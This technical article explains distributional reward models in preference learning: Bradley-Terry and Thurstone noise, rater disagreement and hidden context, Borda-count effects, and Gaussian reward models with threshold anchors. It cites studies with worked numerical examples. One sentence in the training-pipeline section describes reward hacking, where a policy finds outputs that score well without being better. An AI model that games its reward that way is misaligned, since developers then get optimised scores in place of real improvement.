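# Distributional reward models in preference learning

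## Reward models and what a distribution over rewards can describe

A reward model learns to score responses to prompts according to human preferences. Developers use it to train language models and other AI systems. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is usually a single number. A distributional reward model instead outputs a probability distribution over possible scores for each prompt and response, so it can distinguish a response that is almost certainly a 3 out of 5 from one that could be either very good or very bad.

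The usual reason for learning the score instead of writing it by hand is that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The main method that uses reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages in training a modern language model, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

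### The training pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions, and from there it takes three steps.

Developers first collect preference pairs by sampling two responses to a prompt and asking a rater which is better. If several raters judge the same pair, developers can record the share who preferred the first response, a soft label such as 0.75, or only the majority's choice. Many prominent systems record only the majority's choice, according to Halpern and colleagues. Other datasets contain ratings, often from 1 to 5, but Lambert notes that developers most commonly convert these to a chosen and a rejected response too.

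The second step fits the reward model. Engineers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt x and the response y into one number, r(x, y). A preference pair shows which of two numbers should be larger, without fixing either of them. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the missing link:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

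The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Training then looks for the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ this means minimising the loss

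−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. With a soft label c and a score gap z, the loss becomes −c log σ(z) − (1 − c) log(1 − σ(z)), which is smallest where σ(z) = c. A soft label of 0.75 therefore moves the gap towards 1.1. A label that records only the winner keeps increasing the gap until other pairs or a penalty on large scores limit it.

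In the third step the reward model trains the policy, the model whose outputs the developers want to improve. The policy π should earn a high average score while staying close to a reference policy π₀, normally the model from which training began:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E stands for the average over responses that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses, and it grows as the policy favours things that the reference policy would seldom write. The KL coefficient β sets the price of drifting away. Without a penalty of this kind the policy tends to find outputs that score well and are no better, a failure known as reward hacking. The problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out:

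π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so small errors in the reward model can cause large changes in behaviour. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this coefficient.) The formula takes only one number per response, so anyone who wants to train on a distribution must first decide how to turn it into a single number.

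### The noise inside the Bradley-Terry model

A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a scalar, but a standard derivation of the model starts from a random reward. It treats a rater's impression of a response as a utility U(x, y) = r(x, y) + ε, where r is a fixed score and ε is a random error drawn anew each time, and assumes that the rater picks the response with the higher utility. Economists call this a random utility model, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits it to Luce (1959) and McFadden (1973).

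The rater prefers y to y′ whenever the difference in errors, ε′ − ε, is smaller than r(x, y) − r(x, y′). If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, then their difference follows the logistic distribution. Its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than t, is σ(t). The probability that the rater prefers y is therefore σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

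So the scalar model already contains a distribution over utilities, with the same shape and width around every response. The fixed width implies that opinions vary as much about a poem as about the answer to an arithmetic problem.

The formula also holds if the reward is fixed and only the label is random. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, takes this reading, in which the label marks y as preferred to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Separate judgements of pairs cannot distinguish the two readings, because both give the same probability for every pair.

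Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, had proposed a closely related model in 1927, with Gaussian errors in place of Gumbel ones. In its general form each response has a mean utility r and a standard deviation s. The mean is the average weighted by probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The preference probability is then

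P(y ≻ y′ | x) = Φ((r − r′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If s is the same for every response, this curve is hard to tell from the Bradley-Terry curve. A distributional reward model departs from both by letting the size or the shape of the noise depend on the response.

When two responses have mean utilities one point apart, how often raters prefer the better one depends on how much each utility varies. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, raters prefer the better response 92% of the time; if each has a standard deviation of 2, they do so only 64% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can match both figures, but only by setting the score gap to 2.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The central criticism in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is that the scalar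 model absorbs disagreement by shrinking the score gap, which makes a contested response look just like a slightly worse one.

Some models use both kinds of noise, drawing each reward from a Gaussian and then sampling the preference using the Bradley-Terry probability. The extra draw flattens the S-shaped curve, as *RewardUQ* explains, and a very large variance pushes every preference probability towards 50%. The reward distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tried both a Gaussian version and a categorical one, which assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores and can therefore have two peaks.

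### Two responses with the same mean

Suppose raters score two responses from 1 to 5. Every rater gives response A a 3. Half give response B a 1, and the other half give it a 5.

Both responses have a mean of 3. The variance is 0 for A and 4 for B, since each of B's ratings lies two points from the mean. A's cumulative distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 3, while B's rises to 0.5 at a score of 1 and to 1 at a score of 5. The q-quantile is the lowest score at which this function is at least q, so the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles are both 3 for A, but 1 and 5 for B.

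Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a scalar model fitted to the ratings by least squares converges to their mean, so it scores both responses 3. Comparing A directly with B does not help, because the raters who love B choose B, the others choose A, and a soft label of 0.5 again leads a Bradley-Terry model to score the two equally. A majority vote loses more information. If one more rater who loves B joined, the stored label would make B the outright winner and would not record that some people gave it a 1.

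Comparisons with other responses provide some of the missing information. A always loses to a response C that everyone rates 4, while B beats C half the time. No single pair of scores for A and B can reproduce both their tie and their different results against C.

Whether the spread of rewards matters depends on the decision. A developer who wants the highest average rating can ignore it, since A and B have the same average. A medical information service might well choose A because B fails half of its readers badly, and it needs a low quantile or a variance to make that choice. A company that knows its users' preferences could show B to the people who like it. Someone auditing the data would want to find and read responses like B. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend this kind of manual inspection before deployment.

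### Where the spread comes from

In the example, B's two peaks come from raters who disagree. A reward model, or a system built around one, could also put half the weight on 1 and half on 5 for quite different reasons, and the right reaction depends on the reason.

Rater disagreement is common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Leaving out pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Differing preferences about length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and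 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. The samples were small and the researchers devised the categories themselves, but the sorting would have to be very wrong for carelessness to explain most of this disagreement.

The scalar models in that study captured little of the disagreement among raters. One, which the researchers trained by regression on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 1.22 points apart where they disagreed. Those models date from 2024, but Fang and colleagues still describe the single majority label as the standard treatment in 2026.

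More votes of the same kind would measure rater disagreement more precisely, replacing "about half" with "52%", but would not remove it. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, for which no amount of data allows a better forecast than 50%. A new kind of information, such as a record of who each rater is, could reduce the spread. Anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model is called hidden context. Some variation would probably remain even with this information, because one person's preferences shift with mood and setting, as Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*.

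Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited data. Suppose a reward model was trained on hardly any legal questions. Two versions of it that fit the training data equally well might score the same legal answer 1 and 5, even though every lawyer would give it a 5. Enough comparisons on legal questions would bring the two versions together, but more comparisons of poems may not.

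The variance of a predicted label Y for an input X splits into these two parts. Write θ for the model's parameters, about which the data leave some doubt:

Var(Y | X) = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ])

The first term is model uncertainty, and the second is the variance that would remain if θ were known. Suppose a label is 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and two equally plausible versions of the model put the probability of a 1 at 0.9 and 0.1. The combined forecast is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 is model uncertainty. If both versions instead put the probability at 0.5, the forecast and total variance are unchanged, but none of the variance is model uncertainty. New labels are therefore worth collecting in the first case but have almost no value in the second.

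Different reward model designs represent different kinds of uncertainty. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, contrast reward models that output a Gaussian, whose variance represents ambiguity in human judgements, with Bayesian reward models, which keep a distribution over their own weights and so represent what the model has not learned. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method targets hidden context and would still predict a spread with infinite data. The distinction is less clear in practice, and Lou and colleagues, who build one component for each kind of uncertainty, concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart.

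A generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgment, often after reasoning in text, adds its own source of variation. Because it samples its words at random, ten runs on one response could yield five scores of 1 and five scores of 5. More preference data may change how often each verdict appears, but it does not remove the sampling. Always choosing the most probable next word removes nearly all of this variation without new data. Averaging also helps, because the mean of n independent verdicts has 1/n the variance of a single verdict. Neither method measures how much people agree. In their study of split votes, Zhang and colleagues found that language-model judges consistently picked a winner even where human raters disagreed, so a judge's consistency is weak evidence that people agree.

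Finally, the spread can come from what has not happened yet. If the policy has written half an answer and still has to sample the rest, half of the possible endings might earn a 5 and the other half a 1, even if the scoring rule is fixed and everyone accepts it. In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of rewards from a given point onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function, which Lambert defines as the expected remaining return, gives only the mean, while a return distribution gives the probability of each possible return. More data improve the estimate of this distribution but do not narrow the distribution itself. It can narrow if the policy changes, for example if training teaches the policy to finish such answers well every time.

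## What comparisons reveal when raters judge differently

Rater disagreement does more than widen the spread of scores. It can also change which response a scalar reward model ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how in 2023 with a formal model of hidden context. They write the utility of a response y as u(y, z), where z is the hidden context. Each comparison comes with its own random z, and the rater picks the response with the higher utility for that z. The preference probability is then an average over z:

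P(y ≻ y′) = P_z(u(y, z) > u(y′, z))

A tie counts as half a win for each response. The variable z might be the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instruction the rater received, or plain error. If z contains an independent Gaussian error for each response, all with the same variance, the result is Thurstone's equal-variance model.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, but for poorer students the information may determine whether they can afford college. The example doesn't specify utilities, but mentioning the grant might, for instance, lower utility by 1 for 80% of users and raise it by 20 for the other 20%. The mean effect would then be 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 =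 +3.2, yet 80% of comparisons would favour answers that omit the grant.

A Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data sets the score gap to log(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4. The gap would be the same whether the poorer students gained 2 or 2,000. Policy training then amplifies the gap. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy has a quarter of the reference policy's odds of mentioning the grant. With a coefficient of 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of about a million.

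### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

With more than two responses, a Bradley-Terry model often cannot match every preference probability. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out when an exact match is possible. When it is not, Siththaranjan and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats a randomly drawn candidate.

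Halpern and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, give a short proof. A small increase in r(y) changes the training loss in proportion to the difference between the win rate that the model predicts for y and the win rate in the data. At the minimum this difference is zero for every response, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(y″))]

where the average runs over the candidates y″. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

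Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case that shows how much this can differ from other ways of combining opinions. The last column gives the scores that solve the equation above, with F fixed at 0.

| Response | Utility across raters | Mean utility | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| E | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
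| F | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

D has the highest mean, and 60% of raters prefer it to E and 60% prefer it to F. The fitted model still gives E the top score, because 90% of raters prefer E to F. It predicts that D beats E 46% of the time instead of 60%.

D would have ranked above E if nobody had sampled F. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses are in the pool, and adding several paraphrases of F would increase E's lead. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical problem because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and they describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. They also point out that storing only majority votes makes the scores follow a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. D then comes first.

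Another identity in the 2023 paper shows why the size of a gain doesn't affect a response's Borda count. The count equals the response's percentile rank among all candidates for each value of z, averaged over z. If the grant answer is the better of two for a student, it gets the same rank whether it is better by 2 or by 20.

This isn't always a defect, because expected utility gives great influence to a few people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, although critics object that these are often bland. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the table, D would overtake E if slightly more than a tenth of raters, all supporters of D, falsely claimed to prefer F to E.

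### When comparisons recover expected utility

Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which the Bradley-Terry ranking agrees with expected utility. It splits u(y, z) into its mean and a residual. If the residuals are independent across responses and have the same distribution, only the mean distinguishes one response from another, so a response with a higher mean has a higher Borda count. The theorem also requires that any lead in the mean, however small, wins more than half of comparisons. The grant example violates the condition because the grant answer's residual is −4.2 for 80% of users and +16.8 for the rest, while the other answer's residual is zero for every user.

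Pairs on which everyone agrees also keep their correct order, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives from Theorem 3.1. If every rater prefers y to y′, then y does at least as well as y′ against every third response. But these results assume that each response can have any score, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. A theorem in the survey by Halpern and colleagues shows that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank a response above one that every rater prefers.

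A better training method cannot remove the difficulty in general. Theorem 3.4 applies to any deterministic method whose only input is comparisons with z hidden, even if it has unlimited comparisons. The proof uses two responses, A and B, and two populations of raters. A has utility 0 for everyone in both populations. In the first population, B has utility 3 for half the raters and −1 for the other half, for a mean of +1. In the second, B has utility 1 for half and −3 for the other half, for a mean of −1. Half the raters prefer B in each population, so the method receives the same data and must produce the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one population.

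The theorem also covers the mean of a learned distribution, because it does not restrict the method's intermediate computations. Suppose a distributional reward model fixes the answer without the grant at 0. It fits the comparisons perfectly if it gives the grant answer a distribution with 80% on −1 and 20% on +20. It fits them equally well if the 20% is on +1 instead. The mean is +3.2 in the first case and −0.6 in the second.

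Raters' errors can reveal how strongly they feel, since people choose more consistently when they care more, but this helps only to a limited extent. If users in the grant example choose with Bradley-Terry noise, those who lose 1 still pick the grant answer 27% of the time and those who gain 20 pick it almost always. The grant answer now wins about 42% of comparisons, still a minority. The survey bounds the loss in mean utility when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each rater makes one comparison. Let η measure how sharply choices respond to utility. For large η, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable mean utility is at least about η/2 times what the method achieves. For a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and at most of order η².

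### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore set themselves a more modest goal, which is to detect where hidden context matters. In their method, distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution D(y) for each response. The model of a comparison is a contest between two independent draws:

P(y ≻ y′) = P(U > U′), with U drawn from D(y) and U′ from D(y′)

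Training adjusts the distributions to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The mean-and-variance version uses Gaussian distributions, and the categorical version uses ten scores.

They first tested the idea on artificial data. Each response was a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility was a for everyone if a was below 0.8, and otherwise either 2a or 0 with equal probability, so the mean utility was always a. Standard training followed the Borda count rather than the mean utility. The percentile identity gives a response at 0.9 the same Borda count as one at 0.4. The distributional models correctly predicted a large variance for responses at 0.8 and above.

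The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest of two responses and others chose the less harmful. In the combined data, the criterion behind each label is hidden context. The reward models could initially infer it because the two parts of the dataset contained different kinds of prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When they asked GPT-3.5 to apply the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The reward models were fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023.

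To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers computed r², the variance of the predicted means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. A low r² indicates that the visible text explains little of the variation in utility. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models gave the mixture the lowest r², but their values for the helpfulness data differ widely, so a single r² value is weak evidence of how much raters disagree. It is more useful for comparing datasets under one type of model.

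The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher in 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary test pairs in which the model scored higher the response that human raters found more helpful.

| Reward model and training data | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
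| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness only | scalar | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | scalar | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed | scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mixed | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, mixed | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When responses were scored by their means, both distributional models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from scoring each response by its 0.01-quantile, a pessimistic score that penalises responses with conflicting labels. In the categorical model, switching from the mean to the quantile did not reduce helpfulness accuracy, though it was already 2 points below the standard model's. In the mean-and-variance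 model, the switch reduced helpfulness accuracy by 2 points.

On 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is a fall from 47 pairs to 25, which is unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs were tested. The smaller fall, to 20.3%, could easily be due to chance. The published figures include no range across training runs, and the researchers tested only the reward model, without training a policy on its scores. They also partly created the conflict between criteria themselves. The study shows that a learned spread can reveal a strong, known conflict, but it is weaker evidence about the milder disagreements found in ordinary preference data.

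### The cost of independent draws

A rater judges both responses in a comparison with the same z, but distributional preference learning draws the two scores independently. Suppose half the raters score A at 0 and B at 1, and the other half score A at 2 and B at 3, so everyone prefers B. The model draws A's score as 0 or 2 and B's as 1 or 3, each with probability one half. A wins only when it scores 2 and B scores 1, which is one of four equally likely combinations, so the model predicts that 75% of raters prefer B.

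Suppose instead that half the raters score A at 0 and B at 3, while the rest score A at 2 and B at 1. Each response has the same distribution as before, but only 50% of raters prefer B. Assuming the scores are independent still gives a prediction of 75%, because it ignores how they vary together. If their standard deviations are s and s′ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is s² + s′² − 2ρss′, and assuming independence drops the last term.

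The problem affects training as well as prediction. In the first population, the true distributions predict that B wins 75% of comparisons, but B wins 100% in the data. Training will therefore push the model toward false distributions that never overlap, such as a score of exactly 1 for A and exactly 2 for B. This means the learned spread is not an estimate of how much ratings vary. It can still serve as a warning where two criteria conflict, as in the HH-RLHF mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method estimates the distribution accurately.

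### Keeping each rater's judgements together

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding et al., 2024) objects that separate distributions ignore the fact that each rater makes many judgements from one point of view. This matters for sequences of steps. Suppose one group values steps A and B at 1 and step C at 0, and an equally large group has the opposite values. Each step alone is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sequence A, B gives one group 2 and the other nothing, while B, C gives each group 1. Because the three steps have identical distributions, the distributions cannot show that only the second sequence treats the groups equally.

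They concede that this does not matter when a language model produces a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. That is true once the distribution is known. But as the 75% example shows, it does matter when learning the distribution from comparisons, because even a single comparison involves two judgements by one person.

Another approach learns a set of complete reward functions or policies, each meant to represent one group. It treats every recorded preference as a separate objective, which a candidate meets if it ranks that pair correctly. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate meets all the same objectives and at least one more. If the labels contain no noise, the optimal policy for each group is provably Pareto-optimal, but a Pareto-optimal candidate need not match any real group.

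The search uses a procedure called lexicase selection, which goes through the preferences one at a time in random order. For each preference, it discards the remaining candidates that fail, unless all of them do. The last survivor enters the next generation, and the procedure starts again with a new order. The search then makes small random changes to the survivors to produce new candidates. Because each order gives priority to different preferences, incompatible points of view can survive together.

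On the artificial data with the jump at 0.8, the method recovered both groups' utilities, while a Bayesian method that assumed Bradley-Terry noise recovered only one group's. In a grid world where the groups disagreed about which of two doors an agent should use, the method again served both groups, while the baseline served only one.

The language-model results are closer. In the test with safe and harmful responses, the average over the learned reward functions was higher for the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, far below the 32.1% for the categorical model's mean. Pessimistic scoring, which here used the 10th percentile across reward functions, lowered the rate to 15.0%, against 13.4% for the categorical model, a difference of three pairs out of 187. Helpfulness accuracy was also similar, at 65.7% and 66.2%.

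### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A set of reward functions becomes a distribution once each function has a weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, choose the weights to match the raters' votes. For reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that sum to 1, the predicted share of raters who prefer y to y′ is the total weight of the functions that score y higher:

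p̂(y, y′) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(y′)]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if p̂ equals the true share p* for every prompt and pair, and ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε. Each function scores both responses, so the independence problem does not arise. If one function scores A at 0 and B at 1, and another scores A at 2 and B at 3, both score B higher, which gives the correct 100%.

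Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Approximate calibration needs few functions. A set made of the reward functions of k randomly chosen raters, weighted equally, has an expected squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k for any pair, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however many raters there are. This proves that a small set exists, but developers cannot observe raters' reward functions and must find such a set by other means.

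A further theorem limits the weight of outliers, functions that disagree with most raters unusually often, and shows that developers can remove them with a bounded loss of calibration. Because its constants are loose, the theorem guarantees nothing at ε = 0.01 for MultiPref, the dataset of four-way votes from the previous section. The majority there holds 63% of the votes on average, so a function would have to disagree with raters more than 100% of the time to count as an outlier.

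The researchers built the set one model at a time. They trained a reward model on the soft labels, computed the difference between the raters' shares and the current prediction, trained the next model on that difference, and adjusted all the weights. They trained eight models this way for each of four datasets, using Llama-3-8B as the base. Three datasets contained human votes, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models instead. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function that always picks one winner could achieve. The gains levelled off at around six models.

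That benchmark is easy to beat. If raters split 60 to 40, a function that predicts the majority's choice with certainty has a squared error of 0.16. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict the 60%, with a score gap of 0.4, and have no error on that pair. So the result doesn't show that several reward functions forecast votes better than one probabilistic model. Their advantage is that each function represents a consistent point of view and can train its own policy. A system could then show users answers from several policies or let them choose one.

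Calibration does not overcome Theorem 3.4 either. p̂ depends only on the order of the two scores, so the function that represents the poorer students in the grant example could value the information at +20 or at +0.1. Pairwise votes do not fully determine even the orders. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair is tied in both populations, but A is the favourite of half the raters in the first and of nobody in the second. The 2025 study acknowledges this limit and aims to match the votes, not to recover the groups behind them.

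### What linked judgements add

Developers can recover more of this information by recording which judgements came from the same person. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons per rater can identify the whole distribution of rater types, under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on known features of the responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that requires each rater to rank at least three responses. The two results make different assumptions, but both use the fact that several judgements share one z.

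Measuring how strongly users prefer one option to another requires repeated comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by average utility when users choose with Bradley-Terry noise. One comparison per user identifies only the average win probability. Repeating the same comparison d times with each user also identifies the averages of the win probability's higher powers, up to the power d. The utility gap is proportional to the log-odds of winning, and sums of these powers approximate the log-odds with an error that shrinks exponentially in d. The number of repeats needed to rank two models correctly therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the difference in their average utilities. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. One of their algorithms varies the number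 of repeats at random and needed between 1 and 2.24 on average in a simulation.

The result depends on utilities between 0 and 1 and a known noise level. Without that bound on utilities, the grant example would remain difficult. Users who lose 1 would choose the grant answer in about 27% of repeats, so we could estimate the size of their loss. But users who gain 20 would practically never reject it, and no realistic number of repeats could distinguish a gain of 20 from one of 10. The analysis also treats repeats as independent, although people may remember their previous answer. Existing datasets contain little repetition anyway. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

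## Gaussian reward models and the scale that comparisons leave open

Existing datasets seldom include repeat judgments by the same person, so most distributional reward models have to learn their spread from single comparisons. The simplest design gives each response a Gaussian distribution with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). This is Thurstone's general model with a neural network predicting both values, and it is also the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning. Many combinations of r and s predict the same votes, so the learned standard deviations have no fixed unit unless another kind of data sets one.

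### From text to a preference probability

Fang and colleagues start from an instruction-tuned language model and remove the layer that predicts the next word. The rest of the network, the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a long vector ψ(x, y). Two small linear layers, the heads, each compute one number from that vector:

r(x, y) = w_r · ψ(x, y)

s²(x, y) = softplus(w_v · ψ(x, y)), where softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t)

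A linear layer can output negative numbers, but a variance has to be positive, so the softplus function makes the output positive. It turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007, leaving large positive inputs almost unchanged. Training adjusts the backbone and both heads together.

These numbers then enter Thurstone's formula, which holds because the difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, with mean r − r′ and variance s² + s′²:

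P(y ≻ y′ | x) = Φ(z), where z = (r − r′) / √(s² + s′²)

If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 1, then z = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the probability is about 0.76. The loss is the Bradley-Terry model's soft-label loss with Φ in place of the logistic function σ, so for a soft label c it is smallest where Φ(z) = c.

A 60–40 vote therefore requires a z of about 0.25. The model can produce this with a gap of 0.36 and standard deviations of 1, meaning the responses are nearly equal in quality, or with a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 2.8, meaning one response is clearly better on average but opinions vary a lot. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, the Gaussian model could distinguish these two situations if the data contained enough information to separate them.

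### Why the zero point and the scale stay free

Multiply every mean and deviation in the first example by ten. The gap becomes 10, the denominator becomes √200 ≈ 14.1, and z is still 0.71. Proposition 1 in the work of Fang and colleagues states the general result, which takes two lines to prove. For any constant b and any positive c,

((r + b) − (r′ + b)) / √(s² + s′²) = (r − r′) / √(s² + s′²)

(cr − cr′) / √(c²s² + c²s′²) = (r − r′) / √(s² + s′²)

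Adding the same constant to every mean in a Gaussian reward model, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. More comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point or the scale. A Bradley-Terry model also has a free zero point, but its noise has a fixed width, which sets the unit for its scores.

The ambiguity goes beyond two constants because raters compare responses to the same prompt, so b and c can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. A model could double all its means and deviations on legal questions and leave those on poems unchanged. Its deviations would then suggest that legal answers divide people more, although no vote supports this. The shared backbone ties prompts together because it tends to produce similar outputs for similar texts, but that is a property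 of the network, not of the raters.

Even within one prompt, a single vote share is of little use for identifying the contested response. A gap of 1 with deviations of 0.2 and 1.4 also gives 0.76, since 0.2² + 1.4² = 2. If the means are equal, z is 0 whatever the deviations are, so an even split gives no direct information about spread. Comparisons with further responses to the same prompt can narrow this down. Three responses still give only three vote shares for four unknowns (three means and three deviations, less two because the zero and the scale are arbitrary). Four is the smallest number of responses that gives as many vote shares as unknowns, and many preference datasets have only two per prompt.

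The choice of scale affects policy training, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by ten. It also affects any rule with a fixed cut-off, such as discarding responses whose deviation exceeds 2. It doesn't change which response has the higher mean.

The experimental evidence fits the theory reasonably well. When Fang and colleagues trained the plain Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated, so the deviation head added little information beyond the mean head. They also cite a 2025 thesis by Evan Frick, who found that Gaussian reward models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry ones.

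### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Comparisons involve only differences, so the missing information has to come from judgements of single responses. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its utility reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Under the Gaussian model the probability of passing threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k) / s)

Write z_k for the value at which Φ(z_k) = q_k. The two equations r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂ then have one solution:

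s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. The corresponding Gaussian quantiles are z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ = 0, so the deviation is 2/1 = 2 and the mean is −1 + 2 = 1. A response that passed with probabilities 0.98 and 0.50 would have the same mean but a deviation of about 1. One threshold would not be enough to determine both, since a pass rate of 0.84 at −1 fits any mean r and deviation s that satisfy r = s − 1.

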